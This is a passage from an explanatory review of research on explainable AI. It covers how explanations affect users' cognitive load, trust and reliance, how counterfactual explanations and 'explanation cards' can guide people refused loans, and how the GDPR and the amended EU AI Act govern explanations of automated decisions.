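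The two versions can give very different results. Suppose someone rates mental demand at 80, effort at 70, time pressure at 40, performance at 30, frustration at 20 and physical demand at 0. The simple average is 40. If the person also ranks the scales in that order of importance, the weights run from 5 down to 0 and the weighted score is 59. According to *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (2025), researchers often modify the procedure, most commonly by leaving out the weights, which makes studies hard to compare.

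Other researchers ask a single question about effort or difficulty. *Cognitive Load Measurement Methods for Usability Testing* reports that well-designed effort ratings agree with performance and physiological signals, but warns that people differ in how they perceive difficulty and may not report it accurately.

Eye-tracking can indicate mental effort without relying on people's own judgement. *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (2026) explains that pupils widen with mental effort, long pauses on one spot suggest that the reader finds it hard to process, and frequent jumps suggest searching or re-reading. But pupils also react to screen brightness. Response time is easy to record but ambiguous, because a quick answer can mean that the explanation was clear or that the person did not read it.

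Some measures can be mistaken for measures of cognitive load. In Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), *Engaging with AI*, 18 people who received text explanations of advice on diabetes and meals rated the system as more complex afterwards than before (5.8 compared with 5.1), but a system can seem complex without being tiring to use. The study also assigns each type of display an "explanation information load", which is calculated rather than measured from people's effort.

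### Experiments on type, format and amount

An early comparison, *Impact of Explainable AI on Cognitive Load* (Herm, 2023), found that explanations reduced mental effort, some much more than others. The 246 medical students in the analysis judged whether chest X-rays showed COVID-19. Each judged one X-ray without an explanation and one with each of five types of explanation, and rated the mental effort from one to seven.

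| Explanation | Median effort | Correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 49% | 73 seconds |
| How the model works overall | 5 | 55% | 52 seconds |
| Counterfactual explanation | 5 | 65% | 50 seconds |
| Similar X-rays | 4 | 68% | 60 seconds |
| Why not the other diagnosis | 3 | 81% | 39 seconds |
| Which areas of the image mattered | 2 | 87% | 35 seconds |

Students needed almost as much mental effort with the broadest explanation, which covered the model's overall logic, as with no explanation. Herm suggests that this explanation may overwhelm people who are not experts in machine learning. It also fits the task poorly, since the students had to judge one X-ray, not the whole model.

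Without an explanation the students were guessing, so any hint about the diagnosis could have made the task easier. If the marked areas let students infer the model's answer, part of the reduction in mental effort came from knowing that answer. Each type of explanation also appeared with only two X-rays, one from an infected patient and one from a healthy person. A physician had checked that the tasks were equally difficult, but with so few images, an easy X-ray could still make an explanation seem to take less effort.

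The format of an explanation can change how much effort it takes to understand, even when the content stays much the same. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 22 general practitioners each diagnosed lung disease in 40 simulated cases, with advice from a conversational AI. The AI's reasons appeared as a decision tree, a table, highlighted text or a flowchart, and the doctors rated their effort with the NASA-TLX.

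| Format | Cognitive load | Average time | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 6.87 | 93 seconds | 97.3% |
| Table | 7.34 | 88 seconds | 96.8% |
| Highlighted text | 7.92 | 92 seconds | 96.4% |
| Flowchart | 8.35 | 106 seconds | 95.5% |

Decision trees took doctors significantly less effort than each of the other formats. Accuracy did not differ detectably, but it had little room to differ because the doctors chose from three diagnoses and were nearly always right. No format added diagnostic evidence, so the differences in effort probably came from how each format arranged the evidence, although the flowchart also had more boxes and paths to follow. Eight doctors chose highlighted text as their favourite and five chose the decision tree, even though the tree took the least effort.

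Chu and colleagues had predicted that tables would take the least effort. Their mistake points to a weakness in cognitive fit theory. Researchers can't easily tell in advance which display fits a task, and if they decide after seeing the results, they can make the theory fit any outcome.

More information does not always make people report more effort. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) asked 28 US clinicians to diagnose breast ultrasound images with increasingly detailed support. The system first gave only its diagnosis, then added probabilities, then the tumour's location, and finally areas of high and low certainty within that location. After every ten images, the clinicians rated mental demand and stress on five-point scales.

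None of the additions detectably changed mental demand, and all three estimates were slightly below the rating for the diagnosis alone. Stress was 0.39 points higher with the tumour's location (p = 0.015), but not detectably higher with the other additions. Every clinician saw the displays in the same order, so practice may have offset some of the added effort, and fatigue may have added to the stress. Rezaeian and colleagues say in their discussion that the most detailed display increased mental demand, but their estimate for that display is only 0.07 points above the one for the previous display.

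The AI's stated certainty, as well as its explanation, can affect mental effort. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) had 288 people each accept or reject eight loan applications and rate the difficulty of each decision from one to seven. Some decided without AI. Others saw the AI's prediction with its certainty and accuracy, either without an explanation or with similar applicants, a SHAP chart, an if-then rule or counterfactual explanations.

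People rated decisions about 0.4 points easier when the AI was very certain, and followed its advice more often. That certainty was misleading, because the AI was right on two of the four applications where it was very certain and on three of the four where it was not. But people also made more accurate decisions on the high-certainty applications, so these may have been clearer cases.

Participants found counterfactual explanations harder to understand than SHAP charts. Even so, Cau and Spano conclude from an unplanned analysis that counterfactual explanations reduced cognitive load when the AI was right. They base this on an interaction effect of 0.48 points, which measures how much the explanations changed the gap in difficulty between wrong and correct predictions. The explanations may therefore have made correct predictions easier to judge, wrong ones harder, or both.

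### Clear models and missed errors

The best-known evidence that a clear model can hinder people comes from four earlier experiments with 3,800 participants. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked people to estimate New York apartment prices with help from a model that multiplied features such as floor area by fixed weights and added up the results. In the first experiment, the model used either two features or eight, and only some participants could see the weights. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and both versions of the model made identical predictions for typical apartments.

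People who saw the weights of the two-feature model predicted its output best. They did not follow its advice more closely, although doing so would have improved their estimates. The researchers then showed everyone an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its price was far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this error less than people who could not. A second experiment with lower prices gave the same result.

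In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and the disadvantage of the clear model did not appear. In the fourth, it returned, except among people who saw a red warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues take this as support for information overload, meaning that people who are shown the model's weights are less able to notice odd facts about the apartment.

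The experiments did not measure cognitive load, however, and the models in the fourth had only two weights. Two numbers might distract a reader, but they take up little working memory. People may also have been more willing to accept a price when they could see how the model had calculated it. The case for overload is stronger for the eight-feature model with visible weights. In an unplanned analysis of the first two experiments, people who saw this display were the worst at predicting both the model's output and the actual prices.

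Later experiments with other displays do not show that explanations generally make people's decisions worse. When the AI was wrong, named concepts seemed to help people classify emails, and heat maps made almost no difference to the neurosurgeons. Neither study repeats the apartment experiment, whose result may apply mainly to displays that draw attention to a formula and away from the case.

### Faithfulness, length and fit

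None of these experiments shows that faithfulness itself increases mental effort. The apartment model's weights were perfectly faithful, but the comparison group saw no weights rather than false ones. Herm varied the type of explanation, Chu and colleagues the format, and Rezaeian and colleagues the amount of information. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) cites one study in which an explanation's size affected cognitive load and another in which its structure did, but reports that links between load and other properties were less prominent than expected.

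An explanation's length and faithfulness can vary separately. If a program replaced the ten contributions to the fraud score with random numbers, the list would be false but would take just as long to read. The three-row list is quick to read, and every number in it is correct.

Faithfulness may add effort indirectly. If a model uses ten features, a three-row list cannot describe it completely, so a complete explanation has to be longer. A faithful explanation may also give an unexpected reason, such as the snow behind a husky in a photo, that the reader then has to make sense of. But an unfaithful explanation can also take effort. If a heat map highlights the wrong part of an image, a careful reader has to search the rest.

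The audit of eight Shapley variants comes closest to a test, because all its charts looked alike. Reviews took longer with the variant that scored best on deletion, so a chart's content can slow people down even when its length stays the same. Faithfulness may not be the cause, because a chart can score well on deletion without being faithful. Researchers could test this directly by repeating the curve experiment and measuring effort at each level of faithfulness.

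### When extra effort is useful

In Herm's experiment, students who reported more effort were generally less accurate, but those who reported "extremely low" effort were not the most accurate group. Herm suggests that people become careless when a task takes too little effort, although a small sample may also explain the result.

Users probably spend some of the extra time checking the AI. The doctors who diagnosed lung disease took 14 seconds longer per case on average when the AI made more mistakes, but did not report significantly more effort. The increase was largest with decision trees, from 79 to 107 seconds. A doctor can follow a tree quickly if every branch looks right, but may have to recheck the patient's records if one looks wrong. The doctors still got 95.5 per cent of these cases right, compared with 97.5 per cent when the AI was more reliable.

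The loan study offers similar, tentative evidence. In the unplanned analysis, counterfactual explanations were associated with more accurate decisions, but the gain almost disappeared when the AI was right. People therefore seem to have benefited mainly when the AI was wrong, which is also when these explanations may have made decisions harder. Both results would occur if the explanations led people to do extra checking.

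Effort is useful when it can improve the decision. An analyst who confirms that a customer has bought from the shop for four years may have good reason to approve the payment, but looking up codes in a legend does not help the analyst decide. An official reviewing one appeal has time to read all ten contributions, while an analyst with 300 payments to clear usually does not. Limited time also constrains interfaces that deliberately make people think before they accept the AI's advice.

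A rating of mental effort cannot show whether the effort was useful. Researchers would also need to record how often people catch the AI's mistakes, and test them later without the explanation to see whether they learned anything from the effort.

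## When do explanations lower or raise confidence, and is the change justified?

A common complaint about detailed explanations is that they take mental effort and make people less confident. Whether the lower confidence is a problem depends on whether people's original confidence was justified.

### Calibration and reliance

Confidence is calibrated when it matches accuracy. If a fraud analyst is 80 per cent sure of each of 50 decisions and 40 of them turn out right, those ratings are calibrated. If only 30 turn out right, the analyst is overconfident. Good ratings also discriminate, meaning they are higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Someone who gets 76 per cent of cases right and is 76 per cent sure of every one is perfectly calibrated, but the ratings do not help anyone find the mistakes.

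Reliance is what people do with advice, regardless of how they feel about it. They can over-rely by following wrong advice or under-rely by rejecting correct advice. Suppose a person makes 100 yes-or-no decisions with an AI that is right on 80 of them.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 68 of 80 (85%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| Wrong advice followed | 12 of 20 (60%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
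| Wrong advice rejected | 8 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| **Correct decisions** | **76** | **76** |

The explanations prevent four cases of under-reliance and cause four of over-reliance, so the score does not change. But the person now accepts 16 of the AI's 20 errors instead of 12. Whether this change in behaviour looks harmful, neutral or helpful depends on the AI's accuracy. If the AI were right on only 50 cases and the person followed right and wrong advice at the same rates as before, explanations would lower the score from 62.5 to 55. If it were right on 95, they would raise the score from about 83 to 86.5. For the same reason, a high rate of agreement is hard to interpret by itself. The Italian doctors who agreed with 86 per cent of predictions would have looked sensible if the model had been right that often.

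### How explanations lower trust

People who can judge an output for themselves may reject the reasoning behind it. In *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, Springer and Whittaker (2018) asked 41 people to write about an emotional experience while a meter rated how positive or negative the text was. Participants knew the right answer because the feelings were their own. One group saw only the meter, while the other also saw each word coloured by the emotion the model assigned to it. The colours explained the model almost completely, since it did little more than add up scores for single words.

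People who saw only the meter thought it was less accurate the further its reading was from their own view of the text (a correlation of −0.90). When people also saw the coloured words, this correlation almost disappeared (−0.18). People who disagreed with the reading thought better of the system when they could see how it worked, while people who agreed with the reading thought worse of it, because they noticed mistakes in single words. One participant complained that the model had treated "thrilled" as positive in the phrase "I was not thrilled".

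Faulty reasoning had a similar effect in *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking. Participants said they trusted the AI less when its verdict contradicted the evidence on the screen, and some treated logical fallacies in its explanations as a warning. People who corrected the concepts in a concept bottleneck model also rated it lower on one question about trust.

Trust can also depend on whether people got the result they expected. In *How Much Information?* (2016), Kizilcec studied 103 learners on an online course who had graded one another's essays. An algorithm adjusted the grades to correct for harsh and careless graders. Some learners saw only their final grade, some also read a paragraph about the adjustment, and some saw both of these and the individual grades before and after adjustment. Kizilcec then used a questionnaire to score their trust from 0 to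 6.

| What learners saw | Grade about as expected | Grade lower than expected |
|---|---|---|
| Final grade | 4.18 | 3.02 |
| Final grade and procedure | 3.70 | 3.72 |
| Final grade, procedure and individual grades | 3.89 | 2.77 |

Learners who got roughly the grade they expected trusted the system about equally in all three groups. Among learners disappointed by their grade, trust was higher with the paragraph and lower again with the individual grades. Kizilcec concluded that designers should aim for a medium amount of transparency, and later writers often repeat that advice. The evidence is weak, because only 103 people are split across the table's six cells. The three displays also differed in content as well as in the amount of information. The paragraph presented the procedure as a correction for bias, which is reassuring, while the individual grades drew attention back to the disappointing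 result.

The individual grades may also have been hard to follow, since learners who saw them rated their understanding lower than learners who read only the paragraph. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) similarly reports that participants valued detailed explanations, but that too much text or too many numbers often left them tired and confused.

Finally, an explanation can lower trust when it includes an expression of doubt. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed answers from language models to 179 people, who estimated the probability that each answer was right. The answers began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and the estimates fell clearly with each step down in stated certainty. The paper's term for these estimates is "human confidence",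 but they measure trust in a single answer, not people's confidence in their own decisions.

### When lower trust is an improvement

When the AI is wrong, a person who loses trust in it is more likely to decide correctly. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) observes that whether this loss of trust counts as a failure or a success depends on whether the designer wants people to trust the system or to know when not to.

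In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) had 136 people answer questions about short texts with help from an AI that was wrong half the time. People who trusted the AI less, and were less satisfied with its explanations, generally scored higher. Integrated Gradients, which highlighted words in the text, produced the explanations rated lowest for trust and helpfulness. People who saw these explanations scored highest, although the differences in score between types of explanation could have been due to chance.

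However, an explanation can make people more suspicious of all advice without helping them judge which advice is wrong. In the 100-case example, where the AI is right 80 times, suppose an explanation makes the person ten percentage points less likely to follow any advice. The person then loses eight correct decisions and gains two. To break even, the fall would have to be four times as large for wrong advice as for right advice. If the AI were right half the time, the same suspicion would lose five correct decisions and gain five. Experiments that set the AI's accuracy at 50 per cent therefore understate the harm that general distrust would do with a more accurate model.

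Stating uncertainty can justifiably lower people's confidence in a model's answers. Steyvers and colleagues selected responses whose wording matched the model's internal certainty, so that "I am not sure" went with answers that were more likely to be wrong. In this subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. But when people also chose their own answers to multiple-choice questions, they did not get more right. Most of them lacked the knowledge to find a better answer, so knowing that the model was probably wrong did not help.

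### How explanations persuade

The mere presence of an explanation can also raise trust. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) asked 752 people to predict whether a company would hire 40 job candidates. Participants made a prediction on their own, saw a language model's recommendation, and then predicted again. For the first 20 candidates, both they and the AI saw scores for education and experience. For the last 20, participants also saw a personality score, which mattered most, and knew that the AI did not have it.

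| Reasoning shown | Agreement, same information | Agreement, with extra score | Accuracy gained from extra score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

People rightly overruled the AI more often when they had important information that the AI lacked. The increase was smaller if they had seen its reasoning, and they also benefited less from the extra score. The losses were small, two to three percentage points, but the sample was large enough to detect them. The task was artificial, because a formula determined who was hired. A real manager might know better when to overrule the AI, or might defer to it more readily if it used the right jargon.

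The brief and extensive versions had about the same effect, which seems to conflict with Steyvers and colleagues' findings on length. They compared long explanations, typically of 64 to 115 words, with short ones of 24 to 34 words and with bare answers of about nine words. People thought an answer was more likely to be right when its explanation was longer, but the extra words did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The probability that a person rated a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare answers, where 0.5 is guessing.

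The two results may be compatible. Even the brief version in the hiring task contained a complete line of reasoning, and the strongest evidence in the other study is for the step from a bare answer to a short explanation. The studies also used different measures, and a higher estimate does not always change a decision. The models that Steyvers and colleagues used (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o) are now old, but the effect of length does not depend on how good the answers are.

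In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, 320 people predicted incomes or exam results using an AI's prediction, either alone or with an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Only the neutral style clearly increased reliance on the AI compared with the prediction alone, although the researchers had expected reliance to rise as the style became more persuasive. The extreme style slowed people down, and its exaggerated language may have made them suspicious. The researchers found no evidence that explanations substantially changed how well people's confidence matched their accuracy.

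Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested people on questions they could follow but probably not solve. Five groups of 25 participants, all of whom had finished high school, judged whether an AI had correctly answered eight problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers were wrong. The rates for wrong answers below are calculated from the study's other figures.

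| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided arguments and full reasoning persuade people whether or not the answer is right. That is a harsh reading of their figures, because both kinds of explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 14 or 15 percentage points and of wrong answers by only two to five. People were least likely to accept wrong answers when they saw arguments on both sides. But each group made only about 100 judgements of right answers and 100 of wrong ones, so differences of less than about 14 points could easily be due to chance.

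Explanations may persuade by taking attention away from the case. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), eye-tracking showed that people who received explanations looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they were supposed to check. They valued the explanations but did not accept more advice or become more confident in their decisions.

Professionals can also place too much trust in an explained system. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), specialists marked brief disturbances in recordings of people's sleep. Their average trust rating was 8.8 for an AI with explanations and 7.3 for one without, while their confidence in their own manual work was 8.4. At least one specialist performed poorly but praised the AI's accuracy, which the researchers interpret as misplaced trust.

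### The average effect on trust

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust, with an interval of 0.174 to 0.218. They call this moderate in the abstract, but it is weak by the scale in their own text. Squared, it implies that explainability accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in trust. Results also varied between studies, and 78 per cent of that variation was beyond sampling error. The reported spread implies that the true correlation in most settings is between zero and 0.4.

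Atf and Lewis sort the studies by algorithm, type of explanation and display, but they do not test whether any of these moderates the correlation. Their average therefore cannot show for whom, or in which tasks, explanations raise trust. It may not even show that explanations raise trust, because if a study asks people to rate both a system's transparency and their trust in it, people who like the system may rate both highly.

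An experiment on car prices shows how large that difference can be. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026), 200 people judged whether each of 12 cars cost more than $15,000, with advice from an AI that was wrong half the time. About half of the participants also saw SHAP charts. Participants' ratings of the AI's transparency afterwards had a correlation of 0.77 with their trust in its competence. Seeing the charts had a correlation of 0.10 with trust, which is too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size. In the nurse-scheduling study, trust and perceived explainability similarly had a correlation of 0.71, but adding explanations did not significantly raise either.

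Matschak and colleagues focused mainly on harmful switches, in which someone abandons a right answer for the AI's wrong one. They estimated that a one-standard-deviation rise in perceived transparency had a direct effect of −0.26 standard deviations on the number of harmful switches, so people who found the AI more transparent were better at resisting its errors, other things being equal. But they also thought it more competent, which added 0.21, and held it more responsible for the outcome, which added 0.22. The net effect was an increase of 0.17 standard deviations in harmful switches.

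These opposing effects could explain why studies of explanations disagree, but the evidence for them is indirect. People rated the AI after finishing the task, so those who had followed it may have rated it as clear and competent to justify their choice. The net effect on helpful switches, from a wrong answer to a right one, was also 0.17, although none of the separate paths was clear. The charts had no detectable effect on either kind of switch.

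Feedback may affect trust more than explanation does. *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?* reports that making a model interpretable did not reliably raise trust, while showing people how its predictions turned out had a larger and more consistent effect. Neither improved the accuracy of their decisions much.

### Differences between people and cases

The same explanation can help one person resist an error and lead another to accept it. *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025) reanalysed data from 242 people who had judged loan or job applications. Some had seen charts of how each feature affected the prediction, and others if-then rules or summaries of the model.

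When the AI was right, its stated certainty affected people's decisions more than the type of explanation did. The study's estimates imply that people given rules or summaries decided correctly in 49 per cent of cases when the stated certainty was low and 73 per cent when it was very high. With feature charts, the figures were 59 and 81 per cent. Showing uncertainty therefore also leads people to reject some correct predictions.

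When the AI was both wrong and uncertain, the effect of the charts depended on the reader's need for cognition, or how much they enjoy effortful thinking. Over-reliance was lower with charts among people with a low need for cognition (11 per cent, against 28 per cent with rules or summaries) but higher among those with a high need (24 per cent, against 17 per cent without charts). Cau and Spano suggest that the second group thought harder about the chart and persuaded themselves that the AI was right. This surprising result needs repeating, since it rests on 133 decisions and only just reaches statistical significance. The regression coefficients also imply much higher rates of over-reliance in the hiring task, between 62 and 81 per cent, with the same reversal between the two groups.

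### Do detailed explanations lower confidence?

Explanations mostly do not lower people's confidence in their own decisions, contrary to the popular claim. They raised it among fraud analysts and other reviewers, and left it unchanged in the nurse-scheduling study. The closest result to a drop comes from *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), in which people checked factual claims. They were less confident with a language model's explanation than with passages retrieved from other texts, whether their judgements were right or wrong. But people with no help also had low confidence, so the explanation lowered confidence only relative to the retrieved passages.

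The claim has better support for trust, and for two groups of people. Trust fell among people who could judge the output themselves, already thought the system worked, and then saw how it had reached its answer. It also seemed to fall among people who were disappointed by a result and received the underlying figures as well as an explanation of the procedure. The experiments had small samples and involved rating emotions in one's own writing and grading essays. Neither task involved professionals making decisions about other people. When readers are given fluent text on subjects they cannot check, the evidence suggests that more detail tends to raise trust.

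The emotion meter is the clearest case of a faithful explanation that lowered trust. The people who lost trust had found a real fault, because a model that scores single words cannot account for "not". Their lower ratings may have been too low for the reading they had just received, which matched their own, but they were probably more accurate as a forecast of how the meter would handle the next text.

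## What can someone refused a loan or benefit learn from an explanation?

Trust and confidence matter most to people who make decisions with a model's help, while an applicant refused a loan wants to know what to change before applying again, or whether they have grounds to contest the refusal. A bar chart of how much each factor contributed to the model's output is a poor guide to what to change, because it compares the applicant with an average.

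### Searching for the nearest approved application

A counterfactual explanation describes a similar application that the model would have approved. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) recommended these explanations for people affected by automated decisions. It argued that the inner workings of a complex model are hard to explain and may be of little practical value to such people, while a counterfactual explanation is simple to compute and convey.

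Write x₀ for the original application, f(x) for the model's score on an application x, t for the pass mark and d for a measure of distance. The program looks for

x_C = the x with the smallest d(x₀, x) for which f(x) ≥ t

A counterfactual search alters the application many times, runs the model on each copy, and keeps the copies that pass with the smallest changes. It works without information about the model's inner workings. Many practical searches return a passing copy that is close to the original application but may not be the closest.

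The designer must decide how to measure distance, because changes in income, savings and age are not directly comparable. One solution is to divide each change by how much that feature typically varies among applicants. Suppose an applicant would be approved with either $10,000 more in savings or $12,000 more in income. The change in savings is smaller in dollars. But if savings typically vary by $5,000 and incomes by $20,000, the change in savings is 2 units and the change in income is 0.6, so the program recommends a higher income. Neither calculation considers which change this applicant would find easier.

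*Optimal Counterfactual Explanations for Scorecard modelling* (2021) adds that useful advice involves only a few small changes, and that it works only if the lender still uses the same model when the applicant reapplies. In the pooled experiments, counterfactual explanations did not detectably improve decisions, but those experiments tested people judging cases, not applicants seeking a different result.

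### Three assumptions behind a savings plan

In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther and colleagues describe an invented applicant who is 32, earns $50,000 and has $4,000 in her account. The bank refuses her a loan and advises her to raise her balance to $14,000. She plans to increase her income to $55,000 and save $5,000 a year, which would give her the extra $10,000 at 34.

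Her plan depends on two assumptions. One is that neither a higher income nor a balance above $14,000 will count against her (monotonicity). The other is that small changes in other features, such as being two years older, will not matter (stability of the counterfactual). She may also assume that the bank gives similar people the same advice (stability around the input), so that a friend with a similar age, income and balance could follow it too.

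The bank's advice guarantees none of this. It is correct as long as the model would approve one application, from a person aged 32 with an income of $50,000 and a balance of $14,000. The table compares two invented models for which the advice is correct. The regular model approves everyone in this group with at least $12,000. The irregular model approves a small range of applications around the suggested one and refuses those just outside it.

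| Application | Age | Income | Balance | Regular model | Irregular model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32 | $50,000 | $4,000 | Refuses | Refuses |
| Suggested by the bank | 32 | $50,000 | $14,000 | Approves | Approves |
| Saves more than suggested | 32 | $50,000 | $16,000 | Approves | Refuses |
| Carries out the two-year plan | 34 | $55,000 | $14,000 | Approves | Refuses |
| Friend who started with $3,000 and saved $10,000 | 33 | $48,000 | $13,000 | Approves | Refuses |

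A bank is unlikely to choose such an irregular model on purpose, but standard methods can produce one. Günther and colleagues trained a random forest of 20 trees to predict whether Californians had a high income. For one person, the counterfactual explanation involved working more hours, but working even longer than suggested turned the prediction negative again. Someone who receives an explanation cannot tell which kind of model the bank uses.

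A counterfactual explanation describes the approved application nearest to the one that was refused. For a continuous quantity such as money, that application always lies on the edge of the approved region, because otherwise a nearer one would exist. An applicant who falls slightly short of it may be refused again, so dependable advice has to include a small margin beyond the edge. Günther and colleagues prove that, for flexible models, a counterfactual explanation becomes informative about the model's other predictions if it comes with a region in which it stays valid.

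### Explanation cards

Their remedy is an explanation card, which adds such regions to the explanation and describes them in plain language. These regions are easiest to calculate for a decision tree. Each question on the way to a decision sets a limit, such as "balance above $12,000", and together the limits define a region where the tree always makes the same decision.

Suppose the model approves every application from people aged 30 to 36 with more than $12,000 in savings, whatever their income, and the suggested application falls within this group. The applicant would still be approved if she took two years to save the money, as planned, or if she saved more than suggested. If saving took her five years, she would be 37 and approval would no longer be guaranteed.

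To find out who else could follow the same advice, the program moves the box of approvals down by the suggested $10,000, so that it starts at $2,000. It then keeps only the part that overlaps with the box containing the original refusal. If the refusal box covers people aged 28 to 40 with up to $12,000, the overlap is people aged 30 to 36 with between $2,000 and $12,000. The model currently refuses everyone in this group but would approve them if they had $10,000 more.

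Günther and colleagues built a card from German credit data for an applicant who has no savings and is advised to open a savings account with 100 Deutschmarks in it. According to the card, this works only if the savings stay above 100 marks and the applicant does not open a checking account. Housing and other loans make no difference, but a new job or another dependant might. Similar applicants under 26.5 years old get the same refusal and the same advice. Without the card, few people would guess that opening a checking account could undo the benefit of saving.

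The advice on another card, for income predictions, is to get a master's degree and work 32 hours a week instead of 25. The guarantee also covers longer hours, but not a doctorate.

Cards for SHAP need more technical content. In one example, a doctor sees a plot of SHAP values for age, taken from patients similar to the one being assessed. The values rise with age, but this patient's predicted risk falls when the program raises the patient's age and changes nothing else, because a change in age can also alter the SHAP values of other features. A doctor who sees only the plot may wrongly conclude that the predicted risk would be higher if the patient were older. To detect such cases, the program varies the age of each of the 50 most similar patients and draws a band from the smallest to the largest change in the prediction. The doctor should read the plot as showing roughly how age affects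 the prediction only if the band is narrow.

The cards make the provider responsible for stating which conclusions are safe. Previously, the applicant or doctor had to guess. The provider has access to the model and can run the calculations, and software can insert the results into a standard text. A card can also show that the advice is nearly useless, for example if it holds only within a few dollars of the target.

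Nobody has tested whether the cards prevent misreadings. Günther and colleagues leave user studies to future work, although they cite earlier research in which people found counterfactual explanations easier to understand when they gave ranges. A card is longer than the advice alone, and a reader who skips the conditions gains nothing from them. The two counterfactual cards describe single decision trees, which an expert could in principle read directly. Reliable regions are harder to find for a forest or a neural network. The regions also apply only to the current model, so the bank could still refuse the applicant if it retrains the model during her two years of saving.

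### The European right to an explanation

In the European Union, the main right to an explanation comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). When an organisation makes a significant decision about someone solely by automated means, that person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

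A mobile phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that indicated very good credit. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought she should receive the mathematical formula, the value Dun & Bradstreet had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that led to the same value. The expert thought Dun & Bradstreet would also have to list the scores it had calculated over the surrounding year so that she could check this information.

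The Court of Justice ruled that people have a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement. The company must provide an explanation even if its model is complicated, and the explanation must let people understand which of their data it used. If the score CK received differed from the one that led to the refusal, Dun & Bradstreet must explain the difference.

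The ruling also gives counterfactual explanations some legal support. The Court suggested that the Vienna court could accept information on how far different personal data would have changed the result. This support is limited, because the Court left the assessment to the national judges and did not discuss whether such information must stay valid when other facts change. A bank could meet the intelligibility requirement with advice based on the irregular model and still give the applicant a false idea of what would work.

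### The AI Act after the 2026 amendments

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classifies as high-risk, including those that assess creditworthiness or eligibility for essential public benefits. Article 13 requires providers, the companies that supply such systems, to make them transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output. Article 14 requires the systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes understanding their limits, guarding against over-reliance and overriding them. Both articles concern the organisation using the system and its staff. Article 86 gives the person affected a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

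In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the sections of the AI Act that contain Articles 13 and 14. It did not amend Article 86, which is in a different chapter (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). Article 86 therefore took effect on 2 August 2026, the Act's general application date, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) confirms.

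| Provision | Who must do what | Start date for credit and benefit systems |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | The organisation explains a fully automated decision to the person affected | Already in force |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The provider gives the organisation the information it needs to interpret the output | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The provider designs the system for human oversight | 2 December 2027 |
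| AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation explains the AI's role and the main elements of the decision to the person affected | 2 August 2026, with large exceptions |

For AI systems built into regulated products such as medical devices, Articles 13 and 14 apply from 2 August 2028.

Article 86 may be of little use to applicants for some time. The amended Act applies to high-risk systems introduced before the postponed duties begin only if their design later changes significantly. Taken literally, this also exempts a bank's existing scoring system from Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities, such as those that assess benefit claims, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody redesigns them. The rules for classifying a system as high-risk are also postponed, so it is open to dispute whether anyone can rely on Article 86 before those rules take effect.

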